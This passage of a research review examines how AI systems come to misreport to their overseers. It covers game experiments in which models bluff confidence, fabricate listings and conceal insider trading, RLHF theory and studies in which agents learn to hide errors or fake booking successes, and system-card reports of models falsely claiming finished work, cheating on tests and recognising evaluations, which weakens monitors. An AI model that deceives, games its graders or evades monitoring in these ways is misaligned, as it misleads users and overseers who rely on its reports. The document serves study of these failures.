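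The reasoning models may have memorized the formula, which is in many textbooks, instead of deriving it. To check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also asked the models for two more intervals than can exist at each bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the impossible number and gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2 percent of theirs. GPT-5.5 tended to follow the request and send labels such as "Interval 9". So only Gemini 3.5 Flash showed much evidence of detecting the problem.

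Using the intervals usually hurt the AI sender. The hint increased its loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. At b = 0.12, the AI's loss is 0.0496 in equilibrium but 0.0144 if it reveals everything to a receiver who decodes the message. Dividing the range into intervals makes sense only when the receiver expects intervals and responds accordingly, but this receiver learned whatever language the model used.

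The models' openness therefore doesn't show that they prefer honesty. Vagueness didn't increase their payoff in this experiment, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would next run a game in which it does.

Their receiver, a program, also shows how easily a reader can lose information in a message. Its first version converted "Interval 7" to the number 7 and "[0.51, 0.74]" to 0.51, and put both on one scale. It therefore classified GPT-5.5 as a sender with two intervals, although GPT-5.5 had stated the seven-interval equilibrium to six decimal places in most of its messages.

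### An agent that earns a fee for every task

In Arghal and colleagues' confidence game, the agent earns a fee for every task the user delegates, even if it fails, so a dislike of overshooting doesn't restrain its claims.

In the experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, but the effort subtracts 0.5. If she delegates it, she pays a fee of 0.1, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. Her expected payoff is 0.75 from delegating an easy task, 0.05 from delegating a hard one and 0.5 from doing the work herself. She does best by delegating only the easy tasks, but the agent's payoff is highest when she delegates all of them. Only the agent has information about which tasks are easy.

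Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because a user who expected it would blame any failure on bad luck, while admitting that a task is hard would damage the agent's reputation. Able agents draw easy tasks 80 percent of the time and less able ones 20 percent. A user who began with even odds on the agent's ability would therefore put the probability that it is able at 20 percent after an honest "low" report and 80 percent after a "high" one. Failure counts against an agent only once the user suspects that some "high" reports are bluffs.

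Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. The prompt gave the true probability of success, so errors in the model's reports could not come from ignorance. It also described the model as a strategic agent whose signal need not match the truth. Over nearly 4,000 answers, the model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks and 98 percent of easy ones.

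The model's answers varied between runs, but random variation alone would also have produced false "low" reports, and those were rare. The 56 percent figure depends on the prompt. Across five versions, the rate ranged from 56 to 86 percent and was lowest when the model had to write down the payoff it expected from each report before choosing one.

### The same pressure on real questions

A model answering real questions has to estimate its own chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues asked the same model each multiple-choice mathematics question twice, once plainly and once as a move in the game, and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1.

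| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence, but strategic reporting may explain only part of the increase. Confidence rose by 3.5 points while accuracy fell by 6.1, so nearly two thirds of the increase came from the model getting more questions wrong. Arghal and colleagues tried shorter prompts, longer answers and dropping the instruction to reason, but could not find the cause.

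The fourth row is more worrying for a user, who needs confidence to be higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong. That difference halved in the game.

### When reputation holds an agent back

A bluff on a hard task earns the fee now. It fails 85 percent of the time, and if a failure ends the user's trust, the agent also loses the next fee. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the present round and 1 − δ the weight on the next. Bluffing every time is then worthwhile if

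δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which means δ above 0.46. Below that, the agent should bluff on only some hard tasks, often enough that a single failure leaves the user undecided about trusting it again. If its reputation would survive a failure anyway, it should always bluff, however patient it is.

The next table compares these predictions with what gpt-oss-120b did. It gives the share of hard tasks on which the agent claims high confidence.

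| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure would end trust: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| One failure would end trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Trust would survive a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust would survive a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |

The close match in the first three columns of the upper rows is partly luck. The 57 percent is an average over different starting levels of trust. Across those levels, the theory's predictions range from 14 to 93 percent, but the model's rate barely varied. The jump in the last column is where the theory predicts it, however, which suggests that the model weighed the present fee against the next.

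The model made the same jump when its reputation was safe, which the theory doesn't predict. The payoffs it wrote down explain why. When the user was certain to delegate after a "high" report, the model put the chance at 68 percent on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive only 44 percent of that fee. Reputation restrained the model partly because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. By the same reasoning, a model that understood its user better would bluff more.

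The model also bluffed more when the user was more trusting. Bluffing rose by 15 points when her initial belief in the agent's honesty rose from 10 to 90 percent. Under other prompts, the effect of the same change ranged from 0 to 41 points, so this response is not a stable trait of the model.

Evidence on reputation from a simulated marketplace is less encouraging. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote competing product listings. The platform couldn't check the features they listed, but it lowered a merchant's star rating after complaints, which reduced sales. Even when instructed to be honest, the models invented between 63 and 80 percent of the features they added.

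That penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Fabrication fell only when a merchant whose rating had dropped also received a short note with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When the note stayed in view for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 points in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points in two closed models.

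Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the note never mentions honesty and a neutral note sent at the same moments had no effect. But they found that a reminder shown in every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note may therefore work partly as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Either way, these models learned little from a falling rating unless something drew their attention to it.

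For reputation to keep senders honest, receivers must also act on it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played both experts, who could overcharge or sell the wrong amount of treatment, and their customers. Over 16 rounds, repeated dealings did not meaningfully restrain dishonest experts, because the customers did not punish them. The buyers in Yang and colleagues' marketplace, also language models, chose a listing padded with invented features over an honest one at least 80 percent of the time. They could not know that the features were invented, but they also didn't discount the claims to account for the seller's motive.

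### What a sophisticated user can recover

A misreport can hurt a user in two ways. She may misunderstand a report that she could have decoded, which Arghal and colleagues call "exploitation", or the report may no longer contain what she needs, which they call "information destruction". Their naive user loses 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Destroyed information accounts for 71 percent of that loss, or about 48 percentage points. A sophisticated user, who knows how often the agent bluffs, would avoid only the other 20 points.

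A simpler case shows why the split occurs. It has a single round and an agent that is certain to be strategic and reports as gpt-oss-120b did. Compared with doing the task herself, the user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If half of 100 tasks are easy, the agent reports "high" on about 49 of the 50 easy tasks and 28 of the 50 hard ones. A naive user delegates all 77, gaining 12.3 on the easy tasks and losing 12.6 on the hard ones, so she ends up slightly worse off than without the agent.

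A sophisticated user knows that only 64 percent of the "high" tasks are easy, just too few to make delegating worthwhile, so she does everything herself and gains nothing. The following table shows the same calculation for agents with more and fewer easy tasks.

| Easy tasks in 100 | Gain with an honest agent | Naive user's gain | Sophisticated user's gain | Share of the naive user's loss that is destroyed information |
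|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 100% |
| 50 | 12.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 98% |
| 20 | 5.0 | −15.2 | 0 | 25% |

With 80 easy tasks, the sophisticated user knows exactly how often the agent bluffs but still can't do better than delegate after every "high". Her knowledge helps only when it changes her decision, as it does with 20 easy tasks, where she is much better off not delegating. A sophisticated user who has good reason to trust most agents therefore acts much like a naive one, which explains why, in the full results, the share of destroyed information rises from 59 percent when users have little trust in the agent's honesty to 95 percent when they have a lot.

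The overall figure of 68 percent depends on an assumption, because Arghal and colleagues measured only first-round reports. They assumed that in the second and last round every strategic agent claims "high" whatever the task. About two thirds of the naive user's loss falls in that round.

In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game, the AI's reports lose no information as long as it always reports x + b, because each state gets a different report and subtracting b recovers the state. In the confidence game, the AI often reports "high" for both hard and easy tasks, so no correction to the report can tell them apart.

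A finer scale may not be enough to prevent this. On the mathematics questions, the model could report figures like 0.83 or 0.91, and it usually did when asked plainly. In the game, 94 percent of its reports were round tenths and 56 percent were exactly 1. The payoff probably matters as much as the scale, since an AI that earns the same fee for any accepted task has no reason to use the finer grades.

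### When the receiver can check some of the claims

Most real reports mix verifiable and unverifiable claims. A coding agent might report that the tests pass, which is easy to verify, and that the design will be easy to maintain, which is not. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game around such reports and had five models play both roles against one another.

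The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each graded from 0 to 4. Half of the facts are checkable. The sender chooses which facts to make claims about and what to claim, takes a small penalty for each claim, and adds a short persuasive text. The receiver can make a few checks, each with a penalty, and then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out. The sender benefits most from an accurate estimate on some facts and from a high estimate on others. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion.

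The next table covers the games with 12 facts. Fabrication is the distance between claim and truth on checkable facts, exaggeration is the same distance on uncheckable facts, and omission is the share of facts left out. All three are weighted by importance.

| Model | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
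| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Misreporting brought no large advantage. GPT-4.1-mini stated about half of the facts, all truthfully, and earned 0.47, which was more than Gemini-3-Flash and not far below the top sender. GPT-5-mini fabricated very little and earned nearly as much as the top sender. The models also differed in how well they argued, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. Kimi-K2-Thinking fabricated heavily, which worked in these games but less well in the larger ones, where receivers could make more checks and caught the fabrications more often.

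Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are good senders tend to be poor receivers, and vice versa. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash clearly fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles, and five models is a small sample. Gullibility has little to do with the pattern, since all five models were about equally accurate as receivers and their payoffs differed almost entirely because of what they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini had a negative payoff as a receiver because it checked far too much, although its estimates were no worse than those of most of the other models.

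Mahmud and colleagues tested how checking affects the sender by replaying the games between Grok-4.1-Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped fabricating and left out the unfavourable facts instead. The receiver was most accurate when it saw the truth automatically and least accurate when it could check nothing. As claims became harder to check, it also became more suspicious and rejected more true ones.

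Checks therefore turn misreports into omissions, which helps the receiver, even though the sender still chooses what it sees. A credulous overseer may gain less. The receiver in these games knew the sender's incentives and could lower its estimate of anything the sender left out, but an overseer who doesn't think about motives will not wonder why a report doesn't mention security.

### Readers who already know the truth

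If a model misreports in order to be believed, it should do so less when the reader already knows the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays an automated trader that has bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. Somebody then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, the manager who will read the answer knows only what is in the report. In the other, she has already seen the tip.

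Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" or "no" before it picked an answer, because random selection sometimes produces a false answer to which the model gave a lower probability. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when the manager knew. Money played no part in this comparison. The effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point). A follow-up on the exact wording of the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

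This is some evidence that a model's reports depend on whether they will be believed. It doesn't show that models distinguish a credulous reader from a strategic one, because the manager who had seen the tip was informed rather than strategic.

The same experiments are a reason for caution about payoffs that exist only in a prompt. Telling the trader to maximise returns made both models conceal more, even under rules where concealment would forfeit the gains. The increase was smaller under those rules, but a model following the stated objective should have concealed less. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. Stating a motive had much less effect than stating a plan. When the prompt spelled out the tactic of crediting the trade to public analysis, the preference for concealment rose by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24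 in Qwen.

In the numerical game, by contrast, the models' reports followed the bias almost exactly. A prompt may steer a model more reliably when the payoff is a formula with an obvious maximum than when it is part of a story. Neither case is much evidence about a deployed agent, because its tendency to overstate its work would come mainly from training, not from a goal stated in a prompt.

No human read any of these reports. The receivers were a fitted statistical program, a formula for a perfectly rational user, other language models, and a manager who existed only in the prompt. The naive user who loses 68 percent of her gains is also a formula, which delegates after every "high" report no matter how often the agent has failed. A real person would probably become wary after a few failures if she found out about them. But a user who merges a coding agent's code without reading it may not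 discover a fault for months.

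## Does training on human approval teach AI systems to misreport?

A model in a communication game reads its payoff in the prompt and then picks a report. A deployed agent seldom gets such a prompt, but training has already pushed its reports towards whatever evaluators rewarded. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If evaluators reward reports that look good, this process can favour misreports, and the AI can write them without working out anything about its overseer.

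### Selection without strategy

Suppose a coding agent that has failed at a task admits it 95 percent of the time and, purely through randomness in its output, reports "done" the other 5 percent. Evaluators approve 20 percent of the admissions and 60 percent of the false reports, the latter because they don't check the work or can't see the fault. The developer trains the agent to imitate the approved reports, then repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds of a false "done" by 60/20, or 3, so the share of failed tasks reported as "done" rises from 5 percent to 14, 32, 59 and then 81 percent.

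In general, each round multiplies the odds of misreporting by a/h, where a is the share of false claims that evaluators accept and h is the share of honest admissions that they approve. Misreporting spreads whenever a exceeds h. Evaluators who catch 85 percent of false claims will still train an agent to make them if they approve only 10 percent of admissions. The overall acceptance rate a equals α + (1 − α)s, and haste and difficulty raise it as well as credulity, so even evaluators who are all sceptics could teach the agent to misreport.

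Real training methods are more complicated, and many also reduce the probability of outputs that evaluators dislike. This does little to discourage misreporting if training penalizes a false claim that evaluators catch no more than an admission they mark down.

### An evaluator who reads only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI did. An evaluator compares two attempts at a task. She uses what she can see to form a belief about what happened in each attempt, then judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief. She is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she usually prefers the attempt with the higher expected value but sometimes errs. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it learns how good each attempt looks to her and trains the agent to maximise that.

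Sometimes an attempt looks better to her than it is (she overestimates it), and sometimes it looks worse (she underestimates it). Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over everything an agent does, and define two failures relative to the truly best agent:

- An agent shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimate and looks better to the evaluator.
- An agent shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimate but does worse work. A doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, and leaves no time to plan the next one, is overjustifying.

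If training settles on an agent that isn't the best one, and the best one would have scored lower with the evaluator, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof is short. The agent that training favours looks better than the best agent but is worth less, so the gap between apparent and true value has grown. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Either the overestimate has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has fallen, which is overjustification. (The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.)

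In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, the software package from the earlier example. It can skip the installation, attempt it with normal logging, or attempt it with a command that discards all error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she assigns probability q to the agent having hidden a failed installation and 1 − q to it having skipped the installation.

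The values here are illustrative. A working installation is worth 4, skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −3, because the user goes on to build on software that isn't installed. The evaluator then values a silent log at −3q.

| Chance that installation works | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value at q = 0.1 | Apparent value at q = 0.9 |
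|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | skips it | 0 | −0.30 | −2.70 |
| 50% | installs, shows errors | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | installs, hides errors | 0.50 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| 10% | skips it | 0 | −0.30 | −2.70 |
| 10% | installs, shows errors | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10% | installs, hides errors | −2.30 | 0.13 | −2.03 |

When installation works half of the time, the agent should attempt it and show any errors. A trusting evaluator, who puts the chance of a hidden failure at q = 0.1, teaches it to hide them. Her average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.35, so this is deceptive inflation. Any evaluator with q below 1/3 will teach the agent the same thing, because hiding errors then looks better to her than showing them.

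A suspicious evaluator, with q = 0.9, gets the right result here but not when installation works only one time in ten. The agent should then leave CUDA alone, but that produces a silent log, which she interprets as a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation, fail nine times in ten and show her the error, which is overjustification. General suspicion doesn't solve the problem, just as general scepticism towards AI doesn't correct for its motives.

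The evaluator could avoid this problem by updating her beliefs as the agent's behaviour changes. Lang and colleagues point out that if she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true value would be equal on average. She would then be the strategic overseer of the standard model. Once the agent attempts every installation and hides every error, a silent log always means a failure, so q should be 1. An evaluator who keeps q at 0.1 is credulous about the agent's behaviour, even though the log never contained a false statement.

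The model covers only part of the problem of misreporting. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, and they explicitly leave out an AI that tells her how things went. An agent that could also write "CUDA installed successfully" in its summary would have another way to look good.

### What the developer can recover

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF misinterprets the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knew what she believes after every possible log could sometimes infer her values from her choices. In a second example, an agent installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and the normal log mentions only errors. If the evaluator doubts that an empty log means the installation succeeded, standard RLHF teaches the agent to print long logs she would rather not read. In this case, a developer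 who knew her beliefs could infer her values completely from her choices.

In the CUDA example, the human evaluator sees the same success message whether or not the agent discarded errors, so her choices reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. A reward function could greatly overvalue successes with hidden errors, undervalue other successes to compensate, and still fit all her choices. An agent that maximised this reward would hide errors, even if the developer had modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly and had unlimited data.

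Lang and colleagues tested both approaches on four variants of these examples, with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in all four. The version that took account of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because her choices did not fully determine her values. When her choices do determine them, small errors in the developer's model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The larger difficulty is getting such a model, because beliefs differ between evaluators and nobody holds a belief about the complete state of a computer.

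### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to claim to show the effect with human evaluators. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a set problem. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

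The training used automated rewards instead of human feedback. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This was meant to resemble the habits of the evaluators, who wrote two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

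| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training made evaluators approve more outputs but barely made the outputs more correct. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. Evaluators didn't reduce their effort either. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

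The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code tested it instead, but training had prepared the model to pass the kind of tests they wrote. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58 percent, and it was easier to read and its error was easier to find.

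If these results hold for ordinary training, studies of automation bias underestimate how often people would accept errors from an AI trained that way, because those studies planted errors that had not been optimised to escape notice.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study. They noticed that after training, their copies of the reading model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. They then read the code and found two serious faults in the reading task.

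The training software had cut the passages so short that, in 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model scored the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had little basis for judging whether it was. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue better but cannot learn to be correct.

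Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The reward rose during training, and accuracy rose with it, from 49 percent to 72 percent. In the original, the reward had risen while accuracy stayed near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. They therefore found no support for the original claim in this experiment, the only one they corrected.

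With the missing-passage faults restored and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning, as well as on the faults.

Wen's group replied that it had limited the information by design, because real evaluators don't have time to check a long text either. It added that judges in earlier studies also hadn't seen the whole story. The group also argued that popular training software commonly cuts text short, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have no choice. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in those earlier studies had other help checking arguments, and that Wen's group never mentioned the missing passages in its paper. The omission matters because the paper's main claim was that standard practice produces misleading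 behaviour without anyone setting up conditions for it.

The critics seem to be right about what the reading experiments can show, but the experiments are still informative about an extreme case, in which the reward depends entirely on how a report sounds. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands as a measurement. However, a competent developer probably wouldn't have trained such models.

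The programming result is more reliable, but the experiment still had faults. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators. Nobody has rerun this experiment with the faults corrected. Chandna and colleagues dispute how far ordinary training on paid evaluators' feedback leads models to mislead people, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

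### Users who reward a false confirmation

Feedback from users may be a more dangerous source of reward than feedback from paid evaluators, because a user's messages can show what kind of person is giving the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, training made the model more likely to give replies like those rated thumbs-up and less likely to give replies like those rated thumbs-down.

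In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error, and during training the model stopped mentioning it. Often it reported that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as though it had never tried to book, or it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

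All the simulated users in the booking setting could be deceived this way, which is a reasonable assumption when nobody can see the error. In the experiment on gullible minorities, users instead discussed personal problems with a chatbot as they might with a therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

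A model that encouraged everybody would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent, so training favoured a model that could tell users apart. It learned the mixed policy that earns the most approval for an AI that can recognise credulous overseers, though nobody had described the game to it. Recognition was easy because the descriptions indicated almost explicitly who was gullible, but Williams and colleagues found that targeting also emerged when the descriptions differed in other ways.

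Such behaviour is hard to detect from outside. After training in which 2 percent of users were gullible, the model scored no differently than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming false successes and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

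Experiments with simulated users can test what behaviour a training method produces under a given kind of feedback. Here, a simple method applied to a safety-trained model produced the rewarded misreports within a few rounds, and a small minority of gullible users was enough to produce them. The experiments don't measure how many real people would reward a false confirmation, or how easily a model could recognise those people from what they write. The booking conversations also last only two exchanges, so no simulated user gets to the airport and discovers they have no ticket. A real user would, and might give the next conversation a lower rating, but the developer's training data might not connect that rating with the original lie.

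Williams and colleagues didn't test their models on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cited the results of Wen and colleagues as evidence that humans are open to similar effects, but the re-examination has weakened that support. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' ratings, is better evidence that the risk extends beyond simulations. However, that update flattered users, which is a different fault from telling them that a failed booking went through.

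### What deployed models claim to have done

Developers now check for false claims about completed work before they release a model, and publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI has continued the tests for deceptive behaviour that it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, and has added behaviours it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

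Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, lists examples of misreporting from the company's own use. Claude said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't, reported a software release as healthy without sufficient checks, and claimed to have found a security problem based on a test it had never run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's leading model, edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it knew it had not.

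Coding agents have been observed misreporting what they have completed, though most of the published comparisons suggest that this is becoming rarer. In the table below, the first row comes from that card, the next two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last from Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed Anthropic's card for Fable 5.

| What the developer measured | Models compared | Result |
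|---|---|---|
| False claims of completed work in ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 | about 30% fewer |
| Misleading final reports on coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol | about a quarter of the rate |
| Failure to mention that the search tool was unavailable | GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol | about a tenth of the rate |
| Dishonest summaries of code | Claude Fable 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6%, down from 65.2% |

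OpenAI forecast the first figure by having the new model write the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and using an automated judge to label the results. For the second, OpenAI picked tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so the rates are weak evidence of how often users encounter a false report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is also less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

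The model with 30 percent fewer false claims in ChatGPT still took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI simulated its use as a coding agent inside the company. OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. The independent evaluator METR found that it cheated on software tasks at the highest rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited faults in the testing setup, dug out answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. Better behavior in conversation evidently doesn't guarantee better behavior in long coding tasks, where the overseer sees less of the work.

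The coding figures also improved with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and had a monitor flag unwanted behaviour. Minor flags fell from 19.5 percent of tasks to 13.6 percent, and the number of serious flags fell from 73 to 34. The minor flags included overstated confidence and exaggerated success, but not all of them were for misreports.

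There are two reasons to be cautious about this decline. First, the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed some misreports that it would have flagged in the earlier model. Second, Astra's reasoning in the replayed tasks showed signs of knowing that it was in a test 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop in serious flags was just as large when OpenAI excluded these cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but this check only covers awareness that the model puts into words.

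Outside evaluators were more cautious. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it could reason, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A critique, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the largest gains came in tests resembling a security incident OpenAI already knew about, and that the gap between the two models is much smaller in realistic settings.

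Two companies say their AI systems make fewer false reports on several different tests, so a real decline seems likely. Its size is uncertain because developers choose these tests and publish the results for their own products. An overseer who hears that false reports have become rare also has a reason to check less.

The system cards also don't show that human approval caused the misreports. OpenAI suspects that the serious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol came partly from greater persistence at a task. Developers also train coding agents with automated graders, and misreporting spreads under the same condition with a grader as with a person. If a grader accepts a false "all tests pass" more often than it rewards "I could not get the tests to pass", a is larger than h, and training favours the false report.

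## Which changes to overseers or to AI systems make misreporting pay less?

In the models so far, four quantities determine what an AI gains from a false report: the share α of overseers who are credulous, the overseer's cost of checking c, the penalty P when a check exposes the report, and the AI's own bias b. Employers and interface designers can try to change α and c, while P and b are mostly up to the developer who trains the AI.

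Experiments on remedies rarely measure α, the probability that an overseer is credulous. They usually measure the share of wrong output that people accept, which is α + (1 − α)s, where s is the probability that an overseer who isn't credulous accepts a false report. A remedy that lowers this share may make people less credulous or only more attentive, but an AI that wants approval loses the same amount either way. The share of correct output that people accept also matters, because an overseer who rejects everything can't be fooled but gives the AI no reason to be honest.

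### Training and expertise

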